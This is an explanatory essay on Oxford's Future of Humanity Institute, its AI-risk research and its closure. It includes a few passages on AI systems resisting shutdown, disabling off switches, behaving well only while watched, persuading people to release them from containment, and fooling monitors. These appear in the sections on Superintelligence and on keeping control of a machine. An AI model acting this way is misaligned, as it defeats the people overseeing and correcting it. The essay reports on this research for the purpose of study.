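# Oxford and the study of AI risk and AI governance

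## Why did research on AI risk begin in Oxford?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. Its staff studied humanity's long-run prospects and, from about 2010, worked increasingly on artificial intelligence. They wrote much of the early academic work on the dangers of advanced AI, most notably Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Oxford philosophers, including one on the institute's staff, also helped to start effective altruism, a movement that later provided money and people for this research.

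An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. AI safety is technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid serious harm. AI governance is the study and practice of using rules, norms and institutions to steer how people build and use AI. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to their actions' effects on the far future when deciding what to do.

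People worried about thinking machines long before the institute existed. In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than every human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. By the 1990s such ideas had spread among transhumanists, who hope to improve human biology and lifespan radically through technology. The journalist Tom Ough describes one of their online groups, the Extropians, in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of a 2025 book. Its members included Bostrom, the Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on rationality and AI. Universities rarely paid anyone to study these ideas, but Oxford began to in 2005, thanks to one donor.

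### One donor and a philosophy faculty

James Martin was a British-born computing entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books and had foreseen something like the internet in the 1970s. In 2005 the Independent article *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* described his gift as an endowment that would yield about £3 million a year in perpetuity. Ough puts the total at over £70 million, and the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* calls it the largest benefaction in the university's history. The money created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, for interdisciplinary research. The examples in the 2005 article were climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics, and did not include AI.

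Bostrom was by then a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made a case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom and Martin also sat together at a dinner and Martin came away captivated, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

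The fullest account of what followed is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and warns that the history is neither unbiased nor complete. By the report's figures, the Martin School gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than two per cent of the gift. The first grant covered three years.

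FHI ended up in a philosophy faculty mainly because its founder already worked in one. It shared offices in Littlegate House with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which dates from 2003, and for a long time it developed within and alongside the centre. Practical ethics was broad enough to include radical technological change. Probably no other department would have been keener, since most mainstream thinkers then saw AI as a slow-moving field. Academic funders, as Sandberg observes, like research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, all of which FHI lacked when it started.

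The arrangement constrained the institute from the start. Faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and new staff had to write papers that other academics would recognise as philosophy or something close to it. The friction grew as the institute expanded, and in 2024 the university closed it.

### Three researchers and a turn to AI

In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Their largest project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. The Oxford group worked on cognitive enhancement. The staff cared about the subject, but they also needed the funding. Sandberg acknowledges that they produced the required "deliverables" partly to protect time for other questions, and that pursuing grants left people worried about a lack of focus. Even so, between November 2005 and July 2007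 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and chapters, and five books.

Alongside the grants, the institute helped to start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and forecasting, in November 2006. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits the blog with helping to create the rationalist community, since the forum LessWrong grew out of it. A workshop in 2007 led to a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. A conference on global catastrophic risks and an edited book with almost the same title followed in 2008. The book covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, among other subjects. AI was one of several topics at the conference, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building an academic community around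 such risks, because the people involved had until then been scattered across different fields.

FHI turned towards AI between 2009 and 2012. By 2010 its work on enhancement was winding down, because enhancement seemed likely to have a much smaller effect over the coming years than AI or a global catastrophe. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in general in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and produced its own papers. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI, where Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk and an early manuscript of the book circulated. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The Martin School provided a second round of funding, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, for work on the effects of future technology.

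The institute turned to AI risk because an argument seemed deeper to its staff than they had expected, and because its funding had few restrictions, which left them free to pursue it. Most of machine learning's success came later, so the move was not a response to it.

### Effective altruism and the far future

Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, was a computer scientist turned philosopher. He had been persuaded by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away all income above a modest allowance and began to compare charities. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch. Together they set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities that they judge effective.

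In a 2013 paper on global health, Ord showed that programmes varied in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who chose carelessly could easily lose 99 per cent of the good the same money might have done. This is a reason to choose carefully, whether among charities or research topics. FHI adopted this approach, asking where its own work would make a difference that nobody else's would.

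Ideas also went the other way, and these changed the movement more. It had first focused on poverty in the developing world, but its method could also be applied to future people. If a person's wellbeing counts the same whenever they live, future people matter more in total, because they could vastly outnumber those alive now. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" had already argued that, on a view that adds up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, each century of delay in settling space is an immense loss, but extinction is far worse because it forfeits everything that would have followed. If humanity could use its resources for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of the total, the same in expectation as one extra percentage point of extinction risk, so safety should take priority over speed.

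Focusing on AI also required a judgement about where the danger lies. FHI staff argued that the risk from natural hazards was small, because humanity has survived them for a very long time and the fossil record puts an upper limit on how often they can be expected to end a species like ours. Most of the risk, they concluded, must therefore come from human activity. *Superintelligence* then gave a detailed argument for ranking AI among the greatest of these risks. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises the idea of runaway machine intelligence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), agrees that belief in it helped to shift effective altruists' giving from global health towards preventing existential catastrophe.

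In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute named effective altruism and longtermism among the ideas it had helped to start. Longtermism owes about as much to the economist and philosopher John Broome and to Derek Parfit, the Oxford moral philosopher in whose house Bostrom and Sandberg lodged. The case for longtermism also rests on a contested premise. People who refuse to add up the wellbeing of people who might never exist, or who doubt that anyone can steer events so far ahead, will not find the arithmetic compelling. They may still fear AI for the sake of people now alive, if the danger is near and large enough.

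### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book tries to establish whether the risk is large. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The book begins with the ways one could arise: AI software, whole brain emulation, the biological improvement of human brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. Bostrom expects the machine routes to produce the most capable intellects, since a skull does not limit the size or speed of a computer. Having several routes strengthens the case, because if one fails, the others remain possible.

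Bostrom then considers how fast the change, or "takeoff", would be. He calls it fast if the passage from roughly human level to superintelligence lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely because, as Good argued, a machine that can do AI research can improve itself, and the improved version can do the research better. In a slow takeoff, rival projects keep pace with one another and governments have time to react, but in a fast one the leading project may gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to form a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

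Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily be wise. His best-known illustration is a powerful AI given the task of raising a factory's output of paperclips. The AI understands human values but has no goal that would make it act on them, and it turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The thesis is about what is possible and does not by itself show that bad goals are likely. Thorstad mentions, as a reason for doubt, that moral reasoning might improve as general intelligence grows. That would help only if the system were also motivated to act on its conclusions.

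The instrumental convergence thesis explains how odd goals could lead to dangerous conduct. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually be better able to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps its goals intact and has more resources. A system that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would both have reason to resist being switched off. Either could endanger people without being hostile to them, because people use matter and energy that the system could use, and they might interfere with it.

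Bostrom divides the problem of control into limiting what a system can do and shaping its goals. Limits such as isolation from the outside world may fail if the system is capable enough to persuade someone to release it or to find a flaw. Shaping its goals means putting human values into a form a machine will follow, and almost any simple instruction ends badly if taken literally. Testing is of limited help, because a system with the wrong goals has reason to behave well while it is weak and its makers are watching, and to stop once they can no longer correct it. If the takeoff is quick, the makers may get only one attempt.

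*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and would later lead OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Parfit reportedly thought it important. The institute's funding rose sharply after the book's success. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

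Many AI researchers were less receptive. Sandberg recalls practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and says that FHI staff began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them. Even before the book came out, a panel of the field's main American association had complained of a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook the rest. Philosophers who rejected talk of an intelligence explosion mostly either doubted that "general intelligence" is one coherent quantity or denied that machines would approach human-level intelligence any time soon. The second objection has since become harder to defend.

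### Would takeoff be fast?

Thorstad's objection has lasted better, because it grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes what happens next. It starts from Bostrom's own equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the machine does its own design work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the pattern of growth depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If it falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

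Bostrom illustrates the falling case with an example. He assumes that a system doubles in capability every 18 months under constant human effort, and that the machine initially contributes as much effort as the people do. The growth rate is then proportional to *I*(1 + *I*), where *I* is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and becomes infinite at 18. No physical system does that, so the model can hold only for a while, and the dispute is over how long.

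Thorstad gives five reasons to expect it to fail early. First, a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence. Second, good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, it runs only ten times faster. Fourth, chips run into limits of energy, capital and the size of atoms. Fifth, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers' intelligence rose as much.

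The second reason most seriously weakens Bostrom's model. Bostrom inferred from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, that recalcitrance was falling, because he assumed that the effort behind the doublings was roughly constant. But economists estimate that the research effort needed to sustain them rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. With that estimate, the equation implies that recalcitrance was rising.

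The fifth reason is weaker than it looks. It rests partly on the finding that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether intelligence grew linearly depends on the choice of units, which neither Bostrom nor Thorstad can settle by argument.

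AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, which is direct evidence of an early stage of the feedback loop that Good described. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

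A share of the work does not settle the dispute, because it measures who supplies the effort, which is the numerator of Bostrom's equation. Thorstad's case concerns the denominator, and Thorstad says that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, whoever is working on them. Bottlenecks also limit the speedup. A laboratory that got 26 per cent of its work done instantly and the rest at the old speed would move about a third faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 review had become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude produced code faster than people could review it.

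A better test is whether the models themselves improve faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration due to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. The evaluators saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.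 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that they observed no strong diminishing returns.

This counts against the view that returns are already falling steeply, and it makes the claim less extraordinary. But a doubling of pace is far from a thousandfold growth in intelligence, and Thorstad allowed that research often speeds up early on, while easy discoveries remain. Lasting acceleration and an early speed-up that fades would look alike at this point. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace kept rising or slowed if AI took over most of the work while computing power stayed level. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis against its recent philosophical critics, defines it as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute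 to AI research, which is much easier to satisfy than growth by several orders of magnitude.

Rejecting the fast takeoff would not refute the rest of Bostrom's argument, because orthogonality and instrumental convergence do not depend on speed. Thorstad accepts that one can argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but sees three difficulties. Slower growth leaves room for rivals, which makes it harder to explain how one system would dominate. Less powerful systems would be less able to destroy humanity. And a distant threat gives less reason to act now, when safety work may not fit the technology that eventually arrives. The first two difficulties still need an answer, but the third has become much weaker since 2024, now that one of the leading companies attributes a quarter of its research to its own model.

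## What did FHI's researchers find out about AI, and has it held up?

Before *Superintelligence* came out, researchers at FHI studied how slower progress in AI would leave several developers close together, each with a reason to hurry. They also studied how open developers should be, how people could keep control of AI systems, when experts expected human-level AI, and how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Their warnings about misuse have held up well. The expert forecasts they collected have held up less well, and their technical methods worked mainly in small, simple settings.

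### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

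Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. In return it accepts a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

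safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The maximum is 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Take two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1. If both start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. Its rival reasons the same way, and they continue down to 0.5, where gain and cost are equal. Whichever team wins then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster at μ = 1:

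| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger because each suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each is less likely to win in a larger field. More enmity raises it because losing is worse. Knowledge raises it because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must take risks to stay ahead. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than to know only their own. And if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger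 field.

The finding that ignorance is safer could do harm if developers acted on it. Contributors to the EA Forum's *AI race* entry point out that teams who believe this may become secretive, which makes it harder for them to trust one another. Armstrong and colleagues saw this problem too, and their formulas suggest that trust matters more than secrecy. For two bitter rivals who know everything, hiding all the information would cut the risk from 67 to 50 per cent, but halving their enmity would cut it to 42 per cent.

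The model's account of incentives still applies, but its percentages are only illustrations. It assumes one finish line and one winner, with no regulators or customers to punish carelessness. Real companies have released one powerful system after another, and a company that falls behind can catch up. Companies also publish test results, and outsiders compare their AI systems, so they know far more about each other than developers did in 2013, and in the model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous.

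### Openness and the vulnerable world

FHI called its broadest research macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. According to Sandberg, much of it was a search for "crucial considerations", which could completely change a person's view of what to do, like the discovery that they had been holding a map upside down.

In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, since more people could use and improve the technology. In the longer term, publishing code and methods could shrink the leader's lead over its rivals just when it most needed time for safety. The race model shows why this might matter. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's level of safety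 equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the level of safety. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals.

The strongest objection is that secrecy concentrates power. If a few companies keep the most capable systems to themselves, outsiders can't study the systems' flaws or easily resist what the owners do with them. Bostrom accepted that openness makes a monopoly less likely. His argument for secrecy also depends on the leading developer spending its extra time on safety, which nobody can guarantee. The paper is most useful for separating kinds of openness that people still tend to treat as one, such as publishing safety methods and releasing a model.

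In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. A few people would have used it, and no government could have stopped them all. His hypothesis, which he did not claim to know was true, is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing dangerous acts and at solving problems that require global cooperation.

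The remedies Bostrom considered included surveillance of everyone and effective global governance. Many readers objected that these could be worse than the danger. A world government that watches everybody could become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe by FHI's definition. He acknowledged this, so the dispute is about which risk is greater. There is little evidence to settle it, because the technology does not exist yet. The paper makes a good case for watching for black balls, but a weak one for building the surveillance system in advance.

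### Keeping control of a machine

FHI's technical researchers asked how people could stop or correct an AI system. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Their example was a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. These interruptions reduce the reward it gets for working outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, or even to disable the off switch.

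Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it still learns to behave as it would in a world without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property under certain conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the best action that could follow, even if a person stops the system from taking that next action. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change to be safely interruptible. The proofs still stand, but they cover only how interruptions affect learning, not what a system would do if it already had goals of its own and understood its off switch.

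William Saunders, Owain Evans and two colleagues tested a more direct kind of control in "Trial without Error" (2017). For about four hours, a person watched a program learn Atari games and blocked any move the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A second program then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. It prevented all of the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, because the learning program found situations that fooled the imitator. The researchers calculated that harder environments would require an impractical amount of human labour. Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another, and a capable system may still find situations that its monitor misjudges.

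Evans also led the work on TruthfulQA (2021), a test of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The best model answered truthfully 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models generally did worse because they were better at imitating the falsehoods people write. That finding has not held for newer models, which developers train to give answers that human raters prefer. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could get nearly 80 per cent on the test's multiple-choice version without looking at the questions.

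The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked on the problem of interruption at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford institute that studied how to do the most good. In "The Shutdown Problem" (2024), he proved that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their off switch, even when this requires a sacrifice. One solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes an agent with preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers making three paperclips before a noon shutdown to making two, but has no preference between either of these and making ten before an evening shutdown. Such an agent has no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown.

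Thornley and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds. They reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same running time, and the agents learned to vary the time at random while still doing well whichever time they chose. In a 2025 paper, Thornley argued that, with some further conditions, an agent like this would ignore the chance of being shut down at any particular time when making plans. This approach goes further than Orseau and Armstrong's because it removes the motive to resist shutdown even in an agent that can plan ahead. Researchers don't yet know whether large models would acquire such preferences in training and keep them.

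Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that it could consist of many services, each with a limited task. Some services would design or improve others. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligence could, but no part would need a long-term goal or a reason to preserve itself. The main objection is that customers will pay for a system that finishes a long job alone, because having a person direct every step is slow and expensive.

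Companies now sell agents built on general models that can act on their own for hours, which is far from the collection of specialised services Drexler described. But each job still usually has a limited purpose and an end, and developers often divide large jobs among several agents. Drexler was right that great capability does not require a single system with one lasting goal. That is a reason to avoid building such a system, but companies may still build one.

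### When experts expected human-level AI

The British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, but FHI helped make such surveys a regular practice. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported on a survey from 2012 and 2013. Three FHI researchers were on the team for a larger survey in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described the results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same central question to researchers again in 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The newest figures, from April and May 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

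| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 people invited | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine learning conferences | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 2061 |
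| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2,778 authors from six AI conferences and journals (1,714 for this question) | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A panel of experts and superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

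The 2040 date depends a good deal on who answered the survey. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. The conference group's median date was 2040, and the leading researchers' was 2050. On average, the conference group gave a 24 per cent chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, while the leading researchers gave 8 per cent.

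The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more. In 2016, researchers forecast that automating every task was 45 years away and automating every occupation 122, although the two are nearly the same thing. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, but those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

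The forecasts also tend to change with events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a survey from 2019, gave the date as 2060, and the forecast was the same in 2022. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 13 years earlier. Forecasts for mathematics moved by about as much. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to prove theorems worthy of the top journals by about 2059, while those in 2023 expected it by about 2045.

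The 2026 panel's later date does not mean that experts have become more sceptical since 2023. Its milestone excludes physical work, which makes it easier to reach, but it also requires that the AI be on sale and that most of the panel agree it has arrived. The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that the milestone is reached before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of reaching it by 2050 at only about 40 per cent. Even so, the panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

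Sandberg concludes that the surveys revealed little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their accuracy as forecasts. They are better evidence of what the field believed, and they showed that people well beyond Oxford worried about catastrophe.

### Malicious uses

In February 2017 FHI researchers and others held a workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had twenty-six authors, led by Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a defence think tank, a security company and several universities. The report covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and it leaves out accidents and races between developers.

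They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their main argument was that AI can do the skilled labour that convincing attacks require. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. A generic scam email takes little effort but rarely works, while a message that uses details about the victim's life works better but takes skill and time to write. If AI does that work, more people can mount such attacks, against more targets.

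They divided the threats into three domains:

- **Digital security:** automated hacking, personalised scams and attacks on AI systems themselves.
- **Physical security:** swarms of drones, or a commercial robot carrying a bomb.
- **Political security:** mass surveillance, fake videos and personalised disinformation.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on. It also recommended bringing more kinds of people into the discussion and borrowing practices from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws. It proposed further study of two other ideas, assessing the risks of some research before publication and letting customers use a system without receiving a copy of it. Many leading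 companies now sell access this way, though they also have commercial reasons to do so.

In 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the journalist Alexander Martin's article *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, much as the 2018 report had predicted. But the NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new abilities. This is stronger evidence for the forecast that AI would expand existing threats than for the forecast that it would create new ones. The rise also came later than the report's five-year horizon suggested, though smaller numbers of AI-assisted attacks may have gone unnoticed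 before.

Two details in the NCSC's account complicate the 2018 advice. The attackers were using software designed for red teaming, so a practice that the report recommended had also produced a tool for attackers. They often combined it with cheap, capable open models, a drawback of openness that the report had foreseen. Defenders benefit from AI too. Earlier the same month, the NCSC's head said that AI was helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

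The political forecasts have come true in part. In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were still writing, convincing "deepfakes" made with face-swapping software began to spread, including pornographic ones. They took these as an early sign that video would stop being reliable proof. They also predicted that propagandists would take up AI, and since 2024 OpenAI has reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT in covert influence campaigns. They expected AI to make propaganda cheaper but were unsure how much automated accounts could change people's minds, and the bans do not settle that question.

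## Why did Oxford's institutes close, and where did their people go?

FHI closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, while it had more money than it could spend. Its governance researchers had already left in 2021 to form an independent nonprofit, GovAI, which is now about as large as FHI was at its peak. Many people who had worked at FHI went to AI companies, government bodies, other universities and nonprofits, and several still work on the same problems. GPI closed in July 2025 without giving a reason.

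### More money than FHI could spend

For its first decade FHI was short of money. Sandberg traces about 60 per cent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent to the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors. The total was roughly £4.4 million. Amlin's share came with a research question about insurers' reliance on the same few computer models of catastrophes. An error in one model could hurt the whole industry at once, much as shared errors had hurt the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI staff developed a way to score this risk and later handed the work on. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

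Larger grants followed the success of *Superintelligence*. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on existential risk. Press reports that Elon Musk gave FHI £1 million probably refer to the same money, because his donation to the Future of Life Institute paid for most of that round of grants. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a study of how to make decisions when the risks are deeply uncertain.

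FHI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few restrictions. The donation behind the second grant was the largest the faculty had received until then. The grant was three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in eleven years, and much of it remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

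Before that happened, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew to around 40 staff. Some of the growth came from the Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018. FHI's managers had found that many job applicants were attached to narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their work with other people's. The programme therefore paid early-career researchers for two years while they decided what was worth studying. Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021) presented it as a break from the usual competition for grants and publications. FHI advertised about eight salaried places for the second cohort and was willing to consider people who had not yet finished a degree.

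FHI's other contracts were short too, usually two or three years. According to Sandberg, dismissing anyone at the university was practically impossible, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates. FHI offered extensions to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. But short contracts gave established academics with permanent posts little reason to apply, and FHI could have used more people who knew how to deal with a university.

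### GovAI leaves Oxford

The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. He and his colleagues thought solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, since companies and governments would still have to adopt the solution. The programme followed a research group founded at Yale in 2016. In 2018 the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, which grew into FHI's largest team.

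Dafoe's 2018 research agenda divided the subject into three parts. The first was technical and covered how quickly AI might advance, what resources it depends on, and how to measure its progress. The second was political and included whether countries and companies would race one another, when a government might take control of an AI company, and what would happen if governments came to treat AI research as a matter of national security. The third covered what institutions people would choose to govern advanced AI if they could cooperate. GovAI credits the agenda with helping to define the field. GovAI's researchers now work on narrower questions, such as how companies should decide whether to release a model and how governments should control access to computing power.

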